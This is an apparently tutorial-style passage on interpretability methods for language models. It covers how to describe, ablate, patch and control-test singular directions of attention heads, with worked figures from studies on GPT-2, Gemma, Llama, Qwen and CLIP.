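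Deleting the direction would instead remove its whole contribution of about 17, and the mask doesn't show what effect that would have. The direction might, for example, help the model predict that some pronoun follows "isn't". A feminine version of the sentence also needs a pronoun there, so this contrast could not reveal such a role, but a contrast with a prompt that ends where no pronoun fits might. For OV and MLP matrices, a near-zero mask can therefore mean that the direction contributes the same amount on both prompts, not that it has no function.

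For QK masks, Ahmad and colleagues instead multiply each term by its mask and add nothing from the corrupted prompt, because mixing the two would put incompatible attention scores into one head. A near-zero QK mask therefore means that the masked model runs without the term, but the term may still have been active. In head 1 of layer 9, one QK direction gave its highest attention score to the token with the last two digits of the start year in 90.9% of greater-than prompts, yet its mask was 0.00003. Several other directions in the head favoured the same token, some with much higher scores, so this one was probably redundant. The penalty on each mask encourages training to drop such duplicates.

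A high mask doesn't require a large difference in contribution either. The "they" direction in layer 6 has a mask of 1.00, although its difference of 0.38 is slightly smaller than that of the direction in layer 11. The layer 6 direction's two means are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and several later layers can respond to its output, whereas only the last MLP layer comes after the layer 11 direction. Masks and contributions therefore need to be reported together, and neither replaces an intervention such as swapping the coefficients between the two kinds of prompt, which Ahmad and colleagues later did.

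### Finding the text that activates a direction

Prompts from one task show whether a direction distinguishes the cases the researcher had in mind. To find out what else activates it, the researcher has to look at the input side.

The check that takes the least compute is to express the read direction as a list of tokens, as Molina did with pairs such as "Dairy" and "USDA". This uses only the weights, so it can suggest an input to try but can't show that the head responds to it. A token list also can't describe properties such as a token's position.

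Measured values can show whether a direction is active when the behaviour occurs. The first QK direction of head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small gives very high scores to the first token of a text and low or negative scores to the rest. Ahmad and colleagues also saw this pattern in other heads and tasks, and a list of tokens would probably not reveal it. The seventh direction averages 3.52 for names such as "Jerry" and −4.44 for action words such as "went".

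Such descriptions can still hold only for the prompts they came from. Ahmad and colleagues say that the 28th direction of the same head detects the salience of named entities. It scores 4.05 to 5.68 for names at their first mention and only 0.50 for "the". But it scores 2.92 to 3.85 for "and", compared with 2.07 to 3.69 for names at their second mention. In these sentences, "and" comes between two names near the beginning, so the direction may partly respond to early positions. Testing sentences that introduce names late would help distinguish the two explanations.

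For a broader search, researchers can run the model on a large body of ordinary text and collect the passages where the direction's coefficient is highest and lowest. Cho and colleagues did this for the top three singular directions of every attention head in Llama 3.2-1B. They recorded activations on 5 million tokens and asked a language model to describe the 16 most activating examples for each sign of the coefficient.

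Head 25 in layer 11 is the clearest example. On the negative side, its first OV read direction responded to references to Christmas and related holidays, and its second to pumpkin spice and Halloween. The second pair of QK directions also related to festivals and seasonal events, but other directions in the head related to places, so a single label for the head would have left some of these topics out.

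The top 16 examples out of millions of tokens show only what activates a direction most strongly. A direction might respond most strongly to Halloween but respond at ordinary strengths to food in general. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B by giving a language model tools to sample examples across the whole range of activations and to look for contrasting text that doesn't activate the feature. For a singular vector, a researcher could add examples from the middle of each half of the range and weight them by how much the direction contributes there.

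### Testing the description on new text

A description has to predict which text activates the direction, and it has to be tested on passages that were not used to write it. For each direction, Cho and colleagues used 8 examples that activated it and 20 examples of random text that did not. A language model read the description and marked the examples it expected to activate the direction. Cho and colleagues scored the result with F1, which combines the share of marked examples that did activate the direction with the share of activating examples that the model marked.

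The Christmas and Halloween descriptions scored 0.93 and 0.96. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the score for random prediction, but marking all 28 examples as activating would score 0.44, which is a more useful baseline. Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may have abstract or functional roles that descriptions based on wording can't capture. They also warn that a high score alone doesn't prove that a direction is worth interpreting, so this test needs a null comparison too.

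Random text also makes the test fairly easy to pass. If a direction responds to every "from", the description "from, followed by a place" could still pass, because few random passages use "from" in any other way. Passages with "from Monday" or "from scratch" would show that the description is too narrow.

Marking examples as active or inactive also works less well for singular vectors than for sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on most text. A singular vector's coefficient is almost never zero and can have either sign. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a simulator method that keeps more information than an active/inactive label. A language model reads the description and predicts the activation at each token of a new text, and the researcher compares the predictions with the actual dot products. A simulator for singular vectors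 would also have to predict the sign.

### Combining what activates a direction with what it promotes

A description of the input shows when a direction is active, and a token list suggests what it then promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared input-based and output-based descriptions of more than 12,000 neurons and sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The input-based descriptions came from the text that activated a feature most. The output-based ones came from either the top and bottom 50 tokens of its readout or the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature.

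The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued short prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick the texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

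Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and those based on the readout or on logit changes did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three sources beat any single one on both tests, except that a more elaborate method based only on activating text did best on the input test for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. In Gemma-2-2B, the combined descriptions improved on the best single source by 6% to 10%. The readout descriptions did worse on the output test in early layers and improved with depth.

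One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Together, the activating text and the token list suggest that it helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone with only one of them would probably have called it a business feature or a war feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both descriptions for 100 Gemma features and sorted them by how the two were related:

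| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different part of a larger meaning | 23% |
| The token list gives a broader concept than the text | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Among descriptions that had passed both tests, those based on the token list and those based on the activating text were similar less than half the time. Agreement may be less common among features in general, because the comparison left out descriptions that failed either test.

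The input test would need a stricter rule for singular vectors. A sparse feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails, but a singular vector's coefficient will almost always average higher on one set of five sentences than on the other, so a meaningless description would pass about half the time. Requiring all five activating sentences to score above all five neutral ones would cut that chance to 1 in 252.

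A direction may also seem inactive because the test text lacks the input that would activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had never activated on a large body of text and used their output-based descriptions and tokens to write new prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt with a start marker and a single token from the lists was enough. Token lists can help find inputs that a corpus misses, although a feature that responds to an isolated token may still play no part in processing ordinary text.

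*Circuit Insights* (2025) automatically combines a feature's input and output sides into one description. It gives a language model the tokens that activate the feature, those it promotes and those it suppresses. Because the promoted and suppressed tokens often include unrelated terms, the prompt lets the model ignore tokens that don't fit. This makes the descriptions more coherent, but it could also remove evidence that a direction is polysemantic or that its readout is mostly noise. Keeping the original lists next to the merged description, and testing its input and output parts separately, would reveal such cases.

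## Ablating and patching a single direction

A direction may have no effect on the model's output even if its token list is coherent and its coefficient rises on exactly the right text. To test for an effect, researchers change the coefficient while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes the coefficient's normal value, and activation patching replaces it with the value from another prompt.

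### Formulas for changing one coefficient

Write c for the coefficient r·x of one SVD term. Every intervention on that term replaces c with some other number c*, which changes the component's output by

σ(c* − c)w

and leaves the other terms alone. The interventions differ only in where c* comes from.

The first term of the toy head from the opening section has a singular value of 3 and a score of 3.0 for "dog". Suppose its coefficient is 1 on a prompt about a pet, 0.8 on average over many prompts, 0.7 on one prompt drawn at random, and −0.2 on a prompt about invoices. Ignoring normalisation, replacing the coefficient on the pet prompt with c* directly changes the logit of "dog" by 3 × 3.0 × (c* − 1).

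| Intervention | Source of c* | c* in the example | Change in the logit of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Always 0 | 0 | −9.0 |
| Mean ablation | Average over a set of prompts | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| Resampled ablation | A prompt drawn at random, repeated over many draws | 0.7 | −2.7 |
| Patching | A prompt chosen for a particular contrast | −0.2 | −10.8 |

Zero ablation is equivalent to removing the term from the weights:

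M′ = M − σwrᵀ

Models usually store an OV matrix as two factors. Multiplying the output matrix by I − wwᵀ has the same effect, because wᵀM = σrᵀ. It also removes anything the head's value bias writes along w, which the first formula leaves in place unless the SVD included the bias. The remaining terms still form an SVD of the edited matrix, but software may return them with flipped signs. When Millidge and Black deleted a "writing" direction from a GPT-2 head, they had to print both ends of every ranking to confirm that they had removed only that direction.

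Zero and mean ablation give very different results when a coefficient has a large constant part, as with the "herself, Her, her" direction in layer 11 of GPT-2 small. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction's contribution at all, while mean ablation keeps the constant part and tests only whether the variation matters.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

To test necessity, a researcher ablates the direction on prompts where the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour weakens, the direction was needed on those prompts. To test sufficiency, the researcher takes prompts where the behaviour doesn't occur and patches in the direction's coefficient from prompts where it does. To test specificity, the researcher checks whether the intervention leaves unrelated behaviours mostly unchanged, and whether equally large changes to other directions affect the target behaviour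 less.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested the first two separately, using whole attention heads. They added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model which token had changed, or whether none had. They then moved head outputs between this injected run and a clean run of the same prompt. For head output z, the patch into the clean run is

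z_clean + m(z_injected − z_clean)

where m is 1 for the chosen heads and 0 for the rest. Swapping the two runs gives the opposite patch.

In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, patching 32 middle-layer heads from the injected run into a clean run made the model report a changed position more often, even though nothing had changed. The reverse patch made it answer "none" more often, even though a position had changed. Zou and colleagues had to search for the 32 heads separately for each patch, so the heads that can start a report may not be the ones it depends on.

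One or two heads in a later layer help select which position the model reports. Replacing their outputs with clean values made the reported position less accurate. But these heads were not sufficient on their own, because supplying their outputs from an injected run didn't fully restore the reports when the middle-layer heads had clean values.

### Removing the "fire" direction

Millidge and Black removed the "fire" term from head 3 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell substantially, much more than when they removed other terms from the same head. Removing a term associated with ice raised the log-probability of "fire".

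Unlike the token list, the fall shows that on this prompt the coefficient had the sign that promotes fire words and the contribution was large enough to matter. The comparison with other terms makes it unlikely that general damage to the head caused the fall.

It is still a fairly easy test. Layer 22 is the second-to-last of 24 if the count starts from zero, so a term's effect on the logits is mostly direct. The token lists already suggest that removing a term without fire words will have less effect on "fire". The test also used a prompt chosen to call for the word. A fuller test would use many prompts, including some where "fire" is only one of several plausible next words.

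Removing one term from one head or MLP layer was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to processing being spread across the network, and suggest that reliable edits would have to remove several terms at once. Removing a term can lower the log-probability of specific tokens without changing the model's behaviour. If "fire" starts with a probability of 90% and its log-probability falls by 0.5, its probability is still about 55%, so it remains the most likely token. The result is therefore evidence that the direction contributes to "fire" on this prompt, but not that the direction is necessary for producing the word.

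### Swapping the pronoun directions

Ahmad and colleagues patched several directions at once in the pronoun task. On prompts about men, they replaced the coefficients of GPT-2 small's gender-related directions with the average coefficients from prompts about women, and did the reverse on prompts about women. They added the resulting change,

s × Σ σ(c* − c)w

to the final residual stream at the last token. The sum runs over the swapped directions, and s is a strength that they varied from 1, the natural value, to 20.

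The gap in the table is the logit of the correct pronoun minus the logit of the opposite pronoun. Before the swap, this gap averaged 2.53 on "he" prompts and 2.84 on "she" prompts. The flip rate includes only prompts where the model originally predicted the correct pronoun.

| Directions swapped | Prompts | Strength | Average gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | "he" | 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% |
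| All | "he" | 2 | −3.82 | 100% |
| All | "she" | 1 | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| All | "she" | 2 | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| All | "she" | 5 | −9.87 | 100% |
| Masculine only | "he" | 1 | 0.60 | 8.9% |
| Masculine only | "he" | 2 | −0.44 | 43.0% |
| Feminine only | "she" | 1 | 2.05 | 2.8% |
| Feminine only | "she" | 2 | 0.35 | 12.3% |

The "perfect accuracy" that Ahmad and colleagues report for the flips holds only for amplified swaps. At natural strength, the swap reverses most "he" predictions but very few "she" predictions.

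The direction of the change was nearly certain in advance, because a vector added to the final residual stream has only a direct effect, which closely follows its token readout. Ahmad and colleagues had already found that the "her, she" directions have higher coefficients on "she" prompts, so raising those coefficients on a "he" prompt has to raise "she" relative to "he". The experiment's new result is that, at natural strength, these few directions can move the gap by an amount similar to its starting value.

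Amplification also makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. The new coefficient is c + s(c* − c), where c* is the opposite-gender average and s is the strength, so any strength above 1 overshoots that average. On a typical "he" prompt at strength 20, the coefficient of the main "her, she" direction would be about 18, compared with an average of 0.65 (standard deviation 0.04) on "she" prompts. If the prediction flips at that strength, it shows only that a very long vector pointing towards "she" makes the model predict "she".

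The averages also suggest that something besides the swap affected the results. When all the directions are swapped, the gap initially falls by about 2.7 per unit of strength on both kinds of prompt. Extending that line back to a strength of zero, where the swap changes nothing, gives gaps of about 1.6 and 3.75 instead of the original 2.53 and 2.84. Doing the same for the swaps of only masculine or only feminine directions gives the same two numbers. In all four experiments, the edited logits therefore appear to lean towards "she" by an extra 0.9 that doesn't depend on the swap.

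A bias term included in one calculation but not the other would produce such an offset. Without the offset, the average gaps at natural strength would be about −0.2 and 0.1, and the two flip rates would probably be much closer together. Running the whole procedure at a strength of zero would show whether the offset is real.

Ahmad and colleagues don't report a swap with random directions. That control would help rule out a general effect of adding a vector of that length, but the original swap should easily outperform random directions. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the difference between the "she" and "he" token vectors, so a larger effect from the original swap would mostly confirm the token readout. Changing the coefficients inside the heads would be more informative, because the later layers could then respond.

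### Removing background directions from CLIP

Gentile and colleagues used a matched control when they edited CLIP. They tested the edit on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds don't match the birds' habitats, so a model that relies on the background makes many mistakes.

The editing procedure started from COMP's five-concept descriptions of the 4,096 write directions in the last four layers and used no Waterbirds pictures. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each description related to backgrounds or locations, and Gentile and colleagues set the singular value to zero for every direction rated 3 or higher. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions and averaged the results of five runs. They also tried removing whole heads chosen with TextSpan, an earlier method that describes a head by its activations on images. Worst-group accuracy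 is the accuracy on the group of pictures the model handles worst.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions described as background or location | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is stronger evidence for the labels than the pronoun swap, because the directions to remove were chosen using existing descriptions and the edit took effect inside the heads. Removing directions at random lowered accuracy slightly, so general damage can't explain a gain of almost 23 points.

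The control matches the number of directions but not necessarily their singular values or their heads. A stricter control would draw random directions from the same heads, with similar singular values. The test also evaluates the labels only as a group, so a few well-labelled directions could account for most of the gain while others on the list did nothing.

Other edits based on the same descriptions had much smaller effects. Strengthening directions related to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets, while random scaling lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3. Gentile and colleagues also suppressed directions described as unsafe and measured how often an unsafe query returned the matching safe item in the first ten results. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe captions and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images, compared with 46.3% and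 62.3% for a version of CLIP trained for safety. A plausible label therefore doesn't guarantee that editing the direction gives much control over the behaviour.

### Errors in the intervention and the metric

An ablation may remove something other than what the researcher intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, but the output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so each slice contains contributions from every head. The correct method zeroes the head's slice before it enters the output matrix.

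Huang compared the two methods on a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

A similar error could occur with singular vectors if a researcher computes them from a preprocessed matrix and then removes them from the original one. An easy test is to check that the component's output changes by exactly σ(c* − c)w and that setting c* equal to c leaves every logit unchanged.

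The metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, so an ablation could greatly reduce its confidence without changing many answers. The log-probability of the correct answer can show an effect in both cases. Similarly, in the pronoun swap at natural strength, only 4.7% of predictions on "she" prompts flipped, although the average gap fell from 2.84 to 1.01.

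Unusual values are a problem even without amplification. If a coefficient always lies between 0.7 and 0.8, later layers have never received a value of zero, and zero ablation may do damage partly because the input is unfamiliar to them. Mean ablation sets the coefficient to a typical value, and resampling sets it to one that actually occurs. But either value may conflict with the rest of the prompt, for example if one direction indicates a man while every other direction indicates a woman.

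### Redundancy and compensation

An ablation can have little effect because other parts of the model do the same job. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model to recall a code word from earlier in a text and found four heads in its first layer that attend to that word. The table shows the effect of removing these heads from the fully trained model. The loss on ordinary text measures general damage, and higher is worse.

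| Heads removed | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.71 |
| Head 6 | 80.7% | 1.74 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 1.72 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 1.73 |
| All four | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four others in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 in the layer | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The four individual drops add up to about 37 points, but removing the heads together lowers recall by 69. Anyone who tested only head 3 would probably have concluded that it did not contribute. The last row gives an upper limit for the layer, which shows that the four heads account for nearly all the recall the layer supports. The other twelve heads mostly do something else.

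Singular directions can be redundant in the same way, within a head or across heads. Removing them in pairs or small groups would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

A later component can compensate for an ablation by changing its output. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes "backup name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which take over in the indirect object task when the heads that normally copy the name are ablated. For a singular direction, compensation would make the total effect of an ablation smaller than its direct effect. Changing the coefficient inside the component measures the total effect, and making the same change only in the final residual stream measures the direct effect. Comparing the two would show how much the later layers offset. A weak total effect with a strong direct effect means that the direction does contribute, but later layers compensate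 when it is removed.

### Effects no larger than the controls

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected heads.

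That result doesn't show that the heads are specialised for copying. Huang also subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The selected heads averaged 0.139 nats by this measure and random heads averaged 0.011, but random sets did at least as well as the selected heads often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The selected heads clearly matter for copying, but part of their effect may come from disrupting the model in general.

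Random removal can also reduce performance. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu removed six heads chosen with a method for finding specialised heads, and accuracy on a copying task fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing a matched random set lowered it to 10.6%, so about a third of the drop could have come from removing almost any six heads in those layers. Three of the six chosen heads each lowered accuracy by no more than a percentage point when removed alone, so a group result may be weak evidence about any one head in the group.

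The same caution applies to patching, as *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows for attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing five heads from a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of correct answers about adding and subtracting clock times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats for any other type of question. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage, and simple classifiers could identify the type of task from the selected heads. Many researchers would have concluded from these results that the head's output determines which operation the model performs.

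Quirke then patched the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, as that conclusion predicts. But patching from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338 nats, so the patch was carrying something about the prompt in general rather than the instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and found no head that cleanly transferred an operation. One test used singular directions of a head's activations rather than its weights. Moving a small group of these directions raised the log-probability of the intended answer by up to 0.222 nats. The move didn't change the model's preferred answer, even when the alternatives were close, and patches from prompts with the same answer had similar effects.

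A failed patch also needs a control, because the method might not be able to detect the effect. In a Qwen model, Quirke added a known function vector to prompts that didn't specify the task, and success rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for something else. This control showed that the method could detect a direction that supplies a missing instruction, but not that it could detect one that overrides an existing instruction.

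Quirke found a direction that could override the instruction in one of three training runs of a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction. The success rate rose from 4% to 94% as the intervention's strength increased. The best control vector of the same length reached 33%, which would have looked like a real effect if reported alone.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a direction can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. Quirke's summary is that the patch activates a dormant pathway that is causally disconnected from the behaviour under study.

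Two SVD terms are enough to produce it. Let a and b be directions at right angles. A head's output varies along a, but no later component reads a. Later components do read b, but on real text the head never writes along b. Suppose the head's SVD happens to have these write directions:

w₁ = (a + b)/√2, w₂ = (a − b)/√2

Suppose also that the two terms always contribute equally, 1 each on "he" prompts and 5 each on "she" prompts. The parts along b cancel, so the head writes 1.4a on "he" prompts and 7.1a on "she" prompts. Since nothing reads a, the head doesn't affect the pronoun.

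Patching both terms from a "she" prompt into a "he" prompt adds 5.7a, which does not change the output. Patching only the first term adds 4w₁, or 2.8a + 2.8b, and the output changes because later components read the 2.8b. The first term's coefficient differs between "she" and "he" prompts, and patching it affects the pronoun, but the unedited model never uses it to choose the pronoun.

Patching the whole component on the same prompts is a simple check. If patching one term has a strong effect but patching the whole component has almost none, another term may normally cancel the first term's effect. The researcher can then look for terms whose coefficients rise and fall together, and patch them as a group.

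In a 2024 reply to Makelov's group, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the original definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from the way Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions. The example above shows why the label "illusion" can be disputed. If the two coefficients differ on some other kind of text, the head does write along b there, and the patch has exposed a route that the model sometimes uses. But the patch has created an effect that plays no part in the model's behaviour if the coefficients never differ on realistic text. Measuring both coefficients on a broad range of text would help to decide which is the case.

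Some methods search for directions that have a strong effect when patched, and such a search can find illusory directions. Singular vectors have an advantage because they come from the weights alone, but this advantage shrinks if a researcher patches thousands of them and reports only the one with the largest effect.

### Controls for a single-direction test

A random-direction control should change the head's output by the same length as the real intervention, which choosing a random unit vector does not ensure. A head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Ablating a random direction therefore removes, on average, 1/768 of the output's squared length if the direction is drawn from the whole stream, and 1/64 if it is drawn from that subspace. A leading singular direction may account for far more. A fairer control adds σ(c* − c)u on each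 prompt, where u is a random unit vector and the other quantities come from the real intervention. If the intervention changes several directions, the control should use a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

Other singular vectors of the same component are a more realistic comparison, since they also come from the model's weights. In a head with 64 terms, a researcher can apply the same intervention to each term, and if the labelled one has the largest effect, the p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. This is valid only if the researcher chose the term before measuring the effects, for example from its token list. Comparing terms with similar singular values or similar contributions also helps separate the effect of a term's meaning from that of its size. To compare groups of terms, a researcher can follow Huang and draw random sets from the effects already measured, without running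 the model again.

Testing the intervention on other tasks shows whether its effect is specific to the target task. The metric should have room to rise or fall on these tasks, and at least one should closely resemble the target. For a pronoun direction, prompts that call for "they" or for a gendered noun such as "queen" would be more informative than arithmetic. Loss on ordinary text is also useful because it picks up damage that no single task reveals.

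Researchers should also run the intervention at several strengths, starting at zero to catch errors such as a mismatched bias. The main result should be the effect at natural strength. Strengths between zero and the natural value show whether the effect grows steadily, and the range of coefficients on real text sets a sensible upper limit. Interventions above that limit can show what a direction can do, but they are weak evidence of what it normally does.

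A direction should be tested on different prompts from those used to choose or label it. Huang's two halves ranked the 144 heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.974), but both used the same sentence pattern, so new wording is a harder test. For the pronoun directions, the prompts that end in "isn't" could be replaced with sentences where the pronoun comes earlier or is several clauses away from the name.
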